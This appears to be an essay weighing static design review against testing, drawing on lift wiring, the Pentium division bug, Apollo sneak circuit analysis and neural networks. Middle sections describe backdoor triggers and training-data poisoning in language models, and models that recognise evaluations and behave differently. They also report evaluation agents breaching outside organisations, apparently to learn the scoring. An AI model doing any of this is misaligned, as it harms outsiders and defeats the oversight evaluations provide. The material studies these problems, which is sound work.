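# Static design review as an alternative to exhaustive testing

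## What reviewing a design without running it means

Static design review means looking for defects in a system by reasoning about its structure, without running it. Engineers have long read circuit diagrams and program code this way, and researchers now try to do the same with the numbers inside trained neural networks. In dynamic testing, the more familiar practice, engineers run the system on chosen inputs and check what it does. Most serious projects do some of both, but people disagree about how much to rely on each when a system has too many possible inputs and internal states to try them all.

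For software, static review is easy to distinguish from testing. *Static Analysis*, a set of lecture slides by Bernstein, defines static analysis as the automated review of a program, or part of one, before it executes. A glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reproduced by The IT Law Wiki, adds that the aim is to reason over all the behaviours that might arise at runtime. A review, if it works, covers all of these behaviours at once, while a test shows only one.

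### The terms, with a lift as the example

A specification states what a system must and must not do, precisely enough to check. For example, the requirement that a lift must never move while its doors are open becomes a specification when written as "no current reaches the motor while the door switch is open".

In static review, an engineer reads a lift's wiring diagram and traces every route by which current could reach the motor with the doors open, without running the lift. In dynamic testing, the engineer rides the lift, presses buttons and watches the doors. Simulation means feeding the same button presses to a computer model of the lift, which is cheaper and safer but still covers one chosen case at a time. Exhaustive testing would mean trying every possible input from every state the controller can be in. Worst-case testing means running the lift with the heaviest load on the hottest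 and coldest days, on the assumption that failures appear at the extremes first.

That reviewer can make two kinds of error. One is a false alarm, where she reports a defect that doesn't exist. For example, she might report a route that carries current only when someone holds down two particular buttons together, which a mechanical latch makes impossible. The other is a missed defect, where she overlooks a real one. For example, she might not notice that current can reach the motor through a maintenance panel.

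Automatic tools trade these errors against each other. IEEE's overview *Static Analysis* describes a sound analyser as one that never misses a real bug but may produce many warnings about correct code, while less sound tools give fewer spurious warnings but may let real defects through. A theorem about the limits of computation shows that no tool can avoid both errors on every program. A sound analysis of the lift would list every route on the diagram, possible or not, and leave the engineer to strike out the impossible ones. Its guarantee applies only to the kind of defect it covers and only to what is on the diagram, so it could miss a danger created by a wire that an electrician added last year without recording it.

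"Sound" has a second sense. NIST's *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (2020) calls an analyser sound if it produces findings for most of a program and its makers claim that those findings are always correct. Such a tool is useful, but a safety argument usually needs one that is sound in the first sense, because only then can an engineer conclude something from the absence of a warning.

### Counting the cases

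Exhaustive testing works on small problems. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that trying every input of a function with finitely many inputs proves the function correct. A single 32-bit input has 2^32 values, about 4.3 billion, which a machine running a billion tests a second can try in under five seconds. Trying them all can be well worth doing. *The Hoffman Heuristic* reports that the tester Doug Hoffman learned from his work on a massively parallel system that it could take 4 billion computations to find two errors. Sampling a few thousand values would almost certainly have missed both.

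Adding a second 32-bit input makes exhaustive testing impractical. There are then 2^64 cases, about 1.8 × 10^19, and the same machine needs roughly 585 years to test them. Each further bit doubles the time. Lumetta (2018) calculates that the 64-bit adder in a laptop has 2^129 input combinations, which would take over 2 × 10^21 years to test at 10 GHz.

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra used this kind of calculation in his lecture *On the reliability of programs*. His university's computer multiplied 27-bit numbers, so it had 2^54 possible multiplications and, at 2^14 a second, would have needed some 30,000 years to perform each of them once. The machine would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but programmers still needed to rely on the multiplier getting any pair right, because they write in terms of variables and do not know which values will turn up. Dijkstra famously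 concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He also argued that, because trying all the cases of a black box is hopeless, engineers have to study its internal structure.

In most systems, the number of possible tests depends on stored state as well as inputs. *The Impossibility of Complete Testing* (Kaner, 1997) describes a program simpler than those first-term students write, with one loop that runs at most twenty times and five routes through the loop. The program has 5 + 5^2 + … + 5^20 distinct paths, or about 10^14. At five minutes per test, testing them all would take about a billion years.

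Kaner also describes a real bug that he helped create in an office telephone system. Each phone kept a list of calls on hold, with room for twenty entries although the permitted maximum was ten. The designers had overlooked that a caller might hang up while waiting, which left a dead entry on the list. One dead entry did no harm, because the software cleared the list whenever the phone fell idle. The phone crashed only if eleven callers hung up while on hold without the phone ever going idle, and the user then tried to have ten live calls on hold as well. A test in which one caller hung up while on hold would show the phone working normally. The company learned of the fault from stockbrokers whose phones crashed at their busiest moments.

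This example is weaker support for static review than it may seem. The flaw amounts to one missing arrow on a state diagram, but the team had drawn and discussed the diagrams and still missed it, which Kaner himself calls astonishing in retrospect.

Language models have too many possible inputs to test exhaustively. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A computer a trillion times faster would still need as long to test them all as the original would need to test 10^4988.

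Testers therefore sample the possible inputs, so passed tests give only statistical evidence that a design is correct. Sampling can miss a defect that is simple to see in the design but rarely affects the output. For example, the division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor used a lookup table with five missing entries. In *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, Pratt (2005) calculates that the resulting error occurs in about one in 9 billion random double-precision divisions. Someone checking each table entry against its correct value would have had five chances to notice the defect.

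### Corners and the space between them

Engineers usually reduce the number of tests with worst-case testing, which tries only the lowest and highest values of each parameter. A design with 30 parameters (supply voltage, temperature, the tolerance of each component) still has 2^30, or about a billion, combinations of these extremes, which engineers call corners. If simulating one corner takes a second, simulating all of them takes 34 years, so in practice people pick a few corners by judgement.

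Suppose, though, that someone did run all billion. They could still miss a failure in the middle of the range. A small circuit is enough to show it. Connect a 10-volt source with an internal resistance of 10 ohms to an adjustable resistor of R ohms, rated for 1 watt. The power that the resistor has to dissipate is

P = 100R / (10 + R)^2.

The power is 0.83 watts at both the lowest setting, R = 1, and the highest, R = 100, so both pass. At R = 10 the power is 2.5 watts and the resistor overheats, as it does at every setting between about 1.3 and 79 ohms. The corner tests miss this failure because they check only the two extremes.

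The assumption that would have justified them is monotonicity: as any one parameter increases, the quantity of interest only ever rises or only ever falls, whatever values the others take. If that holds, the worst case does sit at a corner, because from any starting point one can slide each parameter in turn to its worse end and never improve matters. An engineer who also knows which end is worse for each parameter needs just one corner out of the billion. But runs at the corners cannot establish that the assumption holds. That knowledge comes from the formula or the circuit diagram, so worst-case testing already depends on a piece of static reasoning, whether or not anyone has done it. (Interval analysis, which computes bounds for a whole range of values at once, is one way to cover the middle.)

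Software can also change its behavior in the middle of an input range. Kaner's example is a routine for chi-square, a statistical function that takes a whole number called the degrees of freedom. The program can use an exact formula when that number is 1, one approximation from 2 to 99, and another from 100 upwards. A tester who follows the textbook and checks the two ends of the permitted range has no reason to try 100, where the method changes, but someone reading the code sees the branch at once.

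### Neural networks and backdoors

A neural network is a stack of layers. In *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes f(Ax + b), where A is a table of numbers, b is another list and f is a simple fixed function. A common choice of f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights are the numbers in A and b. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the intermediate values computed along the way are activations. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file can read them. Activations exist only for a particular input, so a method that records them has run the network, even if it seems only to inspect the network's internals.

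Bollig gives two networks, each with two inputs, three ReLU units in the middle and one output. The first network's weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and a patient reader can work out that it computes max(x1 − x2, 0) + x2, which equals the larger input. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). From these three tests, one would guess that it also returns roughly the larger input, but Bollig says only that it is less clear what this network computes.

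However, we can tell from the numbers that the second network's output never falls below 0.07. The output is 0.07 plus a weighted sum of the three middle values, with weights 0.24, 0.84 and 0.97. ReLU never makes those values negative, and the weights are all positive. The network therefore cannot return anything near −3 when given −5 and −3. This small static review required no forward pass, covers infinitely many inputs, and refutes a guess that three tests had supported. It was easy only because there were three units to inspect.

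Real networks have billions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. Training runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that developers therefore design the rules of training but not the specific behaviours that emerge, and that most individual neurons seem to perform many distinct functions. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, describes such systems as "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah. He contrasts them with ordinary software, which does a thing because a person programmed it to.

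A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a network that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the words "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, and the model was trained to agree with the user instead. The finished model answers about 88 per cent of ordinary questions correctly, but when the question begins with the trigger, it agrees with a user who suggests that Quito is the capital of Peru.

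To find this by testing alone, a tester would have to guess the phrase. The model splits it into four tokens from a vocabulary of 49,152, so there are about 5.8 × 10^18 possible four-token openings. Trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 185 million years. Testers have better methods than blind guessing, but those also run the suspect model to search for an input that triggers it. Khilar proposes subtracting a trusted version's weights from the suspect model's and finding which tokens the difference acts on unusually strongly, all without running the suspect model.

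An attacker doesn't need much access to plant such a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size to make a model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. They chose this crude payload because it is easy to measure during training, but they point out that typical evaluations can fail to detect a backdoor of any kind, since the model behaves normally without the trigger.

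Anyone who holds the file can see every weight in such a network, and the computation is an exact sequence of steps. The network is still hard to review because its weights got their values from training, and none has a stated purpose to check it against. An engineer gives each part of a circuit a purpose, so a reviewer can find, for example, that a resistor meant to limit a current is too small. Bollig's two networks show the difference at the smallest scale. Someone who wanted a maximum could have written down the first, but a reviewer has to judge the second by what it computes, because no single number in it is right or wrong.

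### Test it, review it by rules, or prove it

Advocates of testing accept the counting argument but doubt that it matters as much as it seems to. NIST grants that exhaustive testing is nearly always impossible, but in the applications it studied, one or two parameters caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures required three, four or more. If so, a tester has to cover only the combinations that trigger faults. Testing a running system also covers parts that are missing from the design, such as a wire the electrician forgot to draw.

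Rule-based review relies on the observation that designs of a given kind tend to go wrong in ways specialists already know. Reviewers can write this knowledge down as rules and check every part of a design against them, sometimes with an expert system (a program that applies if-then rules collected from specialists). They don't have to guess the input that would expose a fault, but the rules find only the kinds of defect that somebody thought of.

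Advocates of formal verification hold that neither samples nor rules are enough when a failure would be serious. They want a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets its specification for every input covered. Dijkstra went further and thought such reasoning could eventually reduce the number of software test cases to zero.

These camps disagree on questions that evidence can at least partly answer. One is whether review finds defects that tests and simulation would have missed, or mostly finds the same ones earlier and at lower cost. Another is how many false alarms engineers will read before they stop reading them. A third is where the specification comes from, since a proof is worth only as much as its specification. This last question is especially difficult for a trained network. Bollig notes that nobody can write down precisely when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who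 could do so would probably not need the network. One can specify narrower properties, for instance that a small change to the picture should not change the answer. Rules are even harder to apply to a network, because the rules that specialists have collected concern parts with known purposes, and it is an open question what a rule about a weight would look like.

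## The case for running the system

A test runs the system as built. An engineer who rides a lift is testing its installed wiring, the controller's chip and the work of the compiler (the program that translated the controller's code into instructions for that chip). A reviewer with a diagram has to assume that all of these match their descriptions. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) is best known for showing the limits of testing, but it concedes that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the world however good the proof is.

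Running a system can also reveal defects that nobody thought to look for. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that his sums over prime numbers disagreed, and traced the discrepancy to the Pentium's faulty division. A review of his program would not have revealed the fault, because the program was correct. A tester must have some way to tell that a result is wrong, but doesn't have to list the possible causes in advance.

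Testers also doubt that careful analysis is as reliable as it looks. Companies submit expensive analyses to show that accidents are improbable enough, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls these analyses "so often wrong". A tester can at least attach a number to her result, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that nobody collects figures on how often a property that someone has "proved" turns out to be false.

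The case is even stronger for trained networks. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out that these networks usually lack a specification and that their neurons, unlike a program's variables, have no clear meaning. They define a network's probability of failure as the total probability, in use, of the inputs it gets wrong. A tester can estimate this by sampling inputs as often as they occur in use and counting the errors, without knowing how the network works.

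### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently, in the proportions in which users will supply them. The chance that all n pass is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5 per cent, since a worse system would produce so clean a record less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

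p ≈ 3/n.

If a system passes n trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule, which it credits to Hanley, to surgeons who report series of operations without a death. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the rule puts the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. A chatbot that holds a million conversations a day could still fail nearly a thousand times a day at that rate.

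The bound depends on the tests resembling actual use. As Littlewood and Strigini note, the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and nobody knows how to convert a reliability estimate for one environment into one for another. The bound also depends on someone noticing the failures. If the person judging the results misses half of them at random, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. If that person can't recognize some kind of failure, the tests give no bound for that kind.

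Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how long a system will go on working. They start from no opinion about the failure rate and update on t0 hours without a failure. The chance of surviving a further t hours is then

t0 / (t0 + t).

A thousand hours of testing without a failure give an even chance of another thousand without one, and only a 10 per cent chance of another nine thousand. An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the system will end with a better figure, but little of the improvement comes from the test. In one example, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe that figure before testing starts.

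### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators ask that critical equipment in civil aircraft cause fewer than 10^−9 catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of suffering at least one such failure over 30 years. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating the rate by testing takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would still need about 340 years.

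Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, gave the classic statement of the problem in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target ten times stricter, a 10^−9 chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10^10 hours. They calculated that a single failure would take an average of 1,141,550 years to appear with one copy on test and 114 years with ten thousand. They then examined two ways to reduce the testing required.

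One approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In data from one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, a control system that takes ten inputs a second would meet the reliability target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones take longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

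The other way is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version gets one input in a million wrong, and the errors are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli report, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence would predict. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Testing also cannot confirm independence at the failure rates that matter. If versions fail together once in 10^7 hours, engineers could test them for a hundred years and most likely never see a joint failure.

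These arguments apply less to slow systems that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.32 years of testing would be enough for a program that receives one input a day in service, if each test takes a tenth of a second. They doubt that many real systems qualify, because slow programs usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check every answer. Computers have since become much faster and cheaper. Littlewood and Strigini accept that engineers can now run very long tests on emulators, but say that the doubt is then about whether the equipment runs the tests and checks the results correctly. They also deny having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, although other authors often attribute one to them.

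### Rare triggers and directed search

Suppose a defect appears on one input in a billion. A million random tests will find it with probability

1 − (1 − 10^−9)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or 0.1 per cent. A 95 per cent chance of finding it takes about 3 billion tests. In one sense, the million clean tests have not misled anyone. They show that the failure rate is probably below three in a million, and it is in fact 3,000 times lower. If failures strike at random and do limited damage, that may be good enough.

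The 3/n rule isn't good enough if an attacker put the defect there. It limits how often a system fails in ordinary use, not how easily an informed person can make it fail. Someone who has planted a backdoor types the trigger instead of choosing inputs at random, so for him the failure rate is 100 per cent. Ordinary use also differs from one customer to another, as the stockbrokers with Kaner's telephones discovered.

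Testers therefore rarely rely on random inputs alone. For example, a program might misbehave only when its input begins with a particular eight-letter word, and might check the letters one at a time. A random guess has one chance in 26^8, or about 209 billion, of finding the word. But a tester can record which lines of code each input reaches, keep any input that gets further than the last, and vary it. She then needs at most 26 tries for each letter, or 208 in all. Coverage-guided fuzzers automate this kind of search. For a neural network, testers can similarly calculate which small changes to the input would push the output towards the failure, and make those changes. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems try to make a system misbehave, using knowledge of how similar systems have failed.

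All of these methods need some sign of progress. If the program compares a hash of the whole word instead of single letters, its response doesn't reveal whether one wrong guess is closer than another, and the search is back to 209 billion possibilities. A backdoor whose trigger has no effect until it is complete poses the same difficulty.

A directed search that finds nothing gives no bound on the failure rate. The 3/n rule requires independent draws from the inputs that users will supply, but a searcher chooses each input based on the last result. If ten skilled people attack a model for a month and fail, their failure is some evidence that similar people would struggle, but no formula converts their effort into a probability. Researchers can measure a team's skill by planting defects for it to find, though the result depends on how closely the planted defects resemble real ones.

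### Systems that recognise a test

Unlike a lift, a language model may behave differently when it is being inspected. If it does, even a large and representative set of tests can mislead.

There is experimental evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, published an experiment in which they altered the reasoning a model writes before it acts. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), inserting or deleting thoughts about being tested changed how often the model took covert actions. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the experimenters changed the reasoning themselves.

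*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use when asked. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The examples of real use came from public sources and may differ from any company's actual traffic.

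A model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect one. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models treated the interaction as a test in their written reasoning less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a comparison of two successive Anthropic models by the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5 per cent of the time when asked afterwards and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5 per cent of the time. Unprompted mentions of the possibility fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent between the two models, so someone who checked the transcripts only for such remarks would have concluded that awareness was declining.

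Suppose a model behaves impeccably whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are then evidence about its behaviour in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent. If it recognises every test, the trials give no bound. A model may also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it has worked out that its actions in the test have no consequences.

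Telling a model that the situation is real doesn't reliably stop it from suspecting a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were in real use still indicated 15 to 55 per cent of the time that they were being evaluated. Testers can instead take real conversations, remove the model's last reply and have the model under test write a new one. This works best for chat, because testing an agent (a model that acts through software tools) requires either real tools or very convincing copies.

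### Tests that do harm

Running a capable agent can also harm people outside the test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the evaluation was scored.

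Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as the Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic said in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations.

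These incidents can be read as a success for testing, since the runs exposed behaviour that was in nobody's test plan. But the runs also harmed outsiders, which a reviewer who only reads a file of weights cannot do. Tighter isolation is the obvious remedy, but it may reveal to a model that it is being tested, which can make the evaluation less informative.

### What testers concede

Most testers accept that no feasible amount of testing will demonstrate a failure rate of 10^−9 per hour for a system like a flight controller, and that clean tests don't rule out a planted trigger.

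Advocates of testing do not accept that reviewers can establish what tests cannot. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can compare methods such as formal verification and redundancy only on systems that fail fairly often. For ultra-reliable systems, the choice between methods has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning without experiments. A good track record provides limited evidence. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded in all of n past projects, an observer with no other knowledge should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 92 per cent, which is far too low for a system whose failure could kill hundreds of people. For more ordinary software, researchers have applied reviews and tests to the same programs to see whether reviews catch defects that tests miss.

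Testers can also ask whether anyone should rely on a single piece of software to this degree. Under British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini describe them, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. This limit pushes designers to add separate protection. A tester can demonstrate that failure rate by running about 30,000 demands without a failure, if they resemble the real ones.

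## The case for rule-based review: sneak circuit analysis

Tests are most likely to miss defects that appear only under an unusual combination of conditions. In the 1960s, engineers working on American spacecraft came to believe that many such defects, which they called sneak circuits, leave a recognisable pattern in the wiring. If so, a reviewer can find them on a diagram without knowing which combination triggers them. Boeing's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970), written for NASA after two years of work on the Apollo spacecraft, defines a sneak circuit as a path with a hidden condition that causes an unwanted function or prevents a wanted one.

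A sneak circuit can occur even when every switch and relay works as intended, because the mistake lies in how the designer connected them. Better parts therefore don't help, and a duplicate of the circuit would contain the same unintended path.

Stray current is only one form of the problem. Boeing also counts functions that happen at the wrong time, misleading indicators and misleading labels. For example, if a single lamp lights when either of two valves closes, an astronaut who sees the light can't tell whether both have closed.

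### The four-inch flight

On 21 November 1960, NASA tried to launch Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed Mercury capsule on top of a Redstone rocket. *MR-1*, an account from NASA's history of the project, records that the rocket rose four or five inches at most before its engine shut down and it settled back on its fins. The shutdown signal started the capsule's normal end-of-flight sequence. The escape tower shot up to 4,000 feet, and the capsule released its parachutes while still sitting on the rocket.

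Engineers at Cape Canaveral traced the shutdown to a two-pronged plug in the rocket's tail. As the rocket rose, one prong came out 21 milliseconds before the other. If that happened while the rocket had no electrical ground, a relay could close and send the normal engine cutoff signal. Pre-launch checks could not reveal this, because it happened only when the rocket was not grounded.

This was still a theory two days after the accident, and NASA planned further tests to verify it. The eventual repair fits the theory, since engineers added a ground cable long enough to stay connected until all the other plugs had come out. Rome Air Development Center's *Automated Sneak Circuit Analysis Technique* (1990), a report from a US Air Force laboratory, calls the cause a sneak path, although it puts the shutdown a few seconds after launch.

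The path had probably been in the design for years. Time's *Lead-Footed Mercury* reports that NASA spokesmen said this was the first time in 60 Redstone firings that the connections had separated in this way. The engineers reasoned that ordinary Redstone missiles were lighter and left the pad faster, so the gap between the two disconnections had been too short for the relay to close. By the 3/n rule, 59 clean firings put the failure rate below about 5 per cent, but only for launches like those 59. The Mercury version was heavier, and nobody knew that the extra weight mattered.

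### From wiring lists to patterns

The results of an ordinary design review depend heavily on who does it. ECSS's *Sneak analysis* (1997), a standard for European space projects, notes that a different group of reviewers would be unlikely to reproduce them. Sneak circuit analysis is meant to make the work more repeatable by dividing it into fixed steps.

The analyst begins with the data the factory used to build the hardware, which consists of detailed diagrams of each unit and lists of the pins at the two ends of every wire. Overall system drawings are easier to read, but people draw them by hand from the manufacturing data, and Boeing warns that even slight errors in them can completely invalidate an analysis. Tracing wires from page to page is tedious, so for Apollo the company wrote a program that joined the entries end to end into complete paths. The program also reported wires that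 led nowhere, and using it exposed many errors in the diagrams.

The analyst then redraws each connected group of paths as a network tree, with power at the top and ground at the bottom. The tree shows little besides power sources, switches, loads (the devices that use the current), diodes, grounds and the nodes where branches meet. A circuit that ran across many pages may now fit on one. Plugs that separate in normal operation, like the one on the Redstone, appear as switches.

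The analyst first draws every switch as closed in all its positions at once, so that the tree contains every possible path for current. She later opens switches to remove paths that no real setting could produce. A circuit with 20 on-off switches has about a million settings, but one drawing of the tree covers them all. Boeing tells analysts, in capital letters, not to try to draw all the permutations. They make separate copies only for the planned modes of operation, such as normal, backup and emergency.

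Next, the analyst matches each node to one of a few basic shapes, called topographs. NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electromechanical Systems* (1995) lists five:

- a single line with no node
- a ground dome, where current from one source divides between two routes to ground
- a power dome, where current from two sources meets
- a combination of the two domes at one node
- an H, where a crossbar joins two separate routes from power to ground

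Each shape has a list of clues, which are questions about ways the circuit could go wrong. At a power dome, for example, the analyst asks whether the switches could connect two sources at different voltages. If a 28-volt supply meets a 14-volt supply there, the difference can drive current from one into the other. ECSS's example clues include whether current could be diverted on its way to a device and whether a brief path could exist while a switch changes position. The H has the longest list, with more than 60 clues by NASA's count. NASA attributes almost half of all critical sneak circuits to that shape.

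### Working through an H

*Sneak Circuit Analysis for the Common Man* (Miller, 1989) gives the example of an aircraft cargo door that, in normal use, should open only when the landing gear is down. A separate emergency switch should open it at any time.

The left side of the H runs from power through the gear switch to node A, then through the gear motor to ground. The right side runs from power through the emergency door switch to node B, then through the door motor to ground. The normal door switch is the crossbar between A and B.

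The designer expected current to cross the bar from A to B. When the gear switch is on, A has power, and closing the normal door switch passes that power to the door. When the gear switch is off, A has no power, so the normal door switch does nothing.

But if the gear is up and the normal door switch is on when someone turns on the emergency switch, current reaches B and opens the door, as it should. It also crosses the bar from B to A and runs through the gear motor, which lowers the landing gear.

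| Gear switch | Normal door switch | Emergency door switch | Door motor | Gear motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | off | off |
| off | off | on | runs | off |
| off | on | off | off | off |
| off | on | on | runs | **runs (unintended)** |
| on | off | off | off | runs |
| on | off | on | runs | runs |
| on | on | off | runs | runs |
| on | on | on | runs | runs |

A tester who checks one function at a time won't find the fault. The gear switch lowers the gear. The normal door switch opens the door only when the gear switch is on. The emergency switch opens the door on its own, without moving the gear. The fault appears in only one of the eight switch combinations, but a crew member might produce that combination by trying the normal switch, seeing no movement, and then using the emergency switch without turning the normal one off.

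Trying all eight combinations would reveal the fault, but this becomes impractical once the circuit has a few dozen switches. A reviewer can still check whether current could flow both ways through any single crossbar and, if it can, look at what lies at each end. Here the repair is one diode in series with the normal door switch, so that current can pass from A to B but not back.

Boeing works through a simplified version of the rocket-launch fault in the same way. One coil keeps the engine on and another shuts it off. Current for the first coil normally flows down to node N1 and then to ground through a detachable cable. The shut-off coil is the crossbar between N1 and a second node, N2, where an abort command would arrive. When no abort is commanded, the abort switch connects N2 to ground so that stray voltages cannot trigger one. If the cable detaches too early, N1 loses its usual ground,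 and the current flows through the shut-off coil to N2 and then through the abort switch to ground. The coil operates even though the current is running backwards, and the engine stops.

Each part in these examples does its job when tested alone. Boeing found that sneak circuits came most often from the connections between subsystems. It explained that engineers usually design and test each unit adequately for a fixed environment. But as the system grows, other parts can expose a unit to conditions its designers never considered.

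### What the reviews found

The Apollo analysis began in early 1968 and had uncovered more than 60 sneak circuits by July 1970. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1993) reports 44 for Skylab, the American space station, where the analysts also found unnecessary components and documentation errors.

We can't tell from these counts how many of the findings mattered, or how many of the faults further testing would have found. Boeing reports that crews could avoid most of the Apollo sneak circuits by changing their procedures. This made the findings easy to act on, and it suggests that many of the circuits depended on particular switch settings. But they weren't necessarily trivial, since the crew can also avoid the cargo-door fault by always turning off the normal switch first.

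At least one Apollo finding concerned a fault that could kill the crew. *Apollo Experience Report* (Johnson, 1975) describes a December 1971 bulletin about the system that released the command module's parachutes. If one ground connection failed, current could take an unintended path and release parachutes while the cover above them was still in place. Engineers added a second ground wire from Apollo 16 onwards. The unintended path was a design error, but it was not a pure sneak circuit because a connection had to fail first. Designers had added relays in a neighbouring box and wired them to the original controller from outside instead of redesigning it.

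The fault had very likely gone undetected through years of testing and several flights. Johnson records a July 1965 decision to add relays to that box so that no single failure could release the parachutes. If those are the relays in question, a safety measure created the hazard, and every crewed Apollo flight before Apollo 16 carried it. The analysts were also slow to find it, having reviewed Apollo's circuits for almost four years before they issued the bulletin.

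Testing found some unplanned interactions too. During a ground test for Apollo 13, the spacecraft, rocket and test equipment formed a loop that switched the abort relays on and off about 1,200 times before the operator cut the power. Someone had changed the test procedure and left two switches in different positions. Johnson concludes that everyone concerned should review such changes very carefully. One could as easily conclude that testers should vary their procedures more often, since the usual switch positions had never revealed the loop.

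NASA (1991) reports that a small research rocket ignited while a worker was inserting a plug, and that investigators considered a sneak circuit the highly probable cause.

### The price, and attempts to lower it

Boeing, which was selling sneak circuit analysis as a service, describes it as "expensive, but worthwhile" and argues that one sneak circuit can cost more than the entire review. NASA's more cautious 1995 guideline recommends the analysis only where there is a high potential for a hazard, because the analysis is expensive, but neither source gives a price.

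Much of the cost is labour. Miller writes that a large system typically produces hundreds of network trees and that only a team of specially trained analysts can apply the clue lists to them. The contractors regarded many of these lists as trade secrets, and the method had become known as a "black art". The analysis also requires accurate, production-level drawings, which become available only when changing the design is already expensive.

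Miller turned the experience behind the clues into rules that any circuit designer could follow from the start. One rule is that all the current for a device should come from one power source and return to one ground. Another is to put switches on the power side of a device, never on the ground side. If a switch on the ground side opens, the device still has power, and current may flow backwards through something else to reach ground. Where a plug has to interrupt the ground connection, the ground wiring should branch in the same way as the power wiring. Each rule removes a class of sneak circuits but gives the designer somewhat less freedom.

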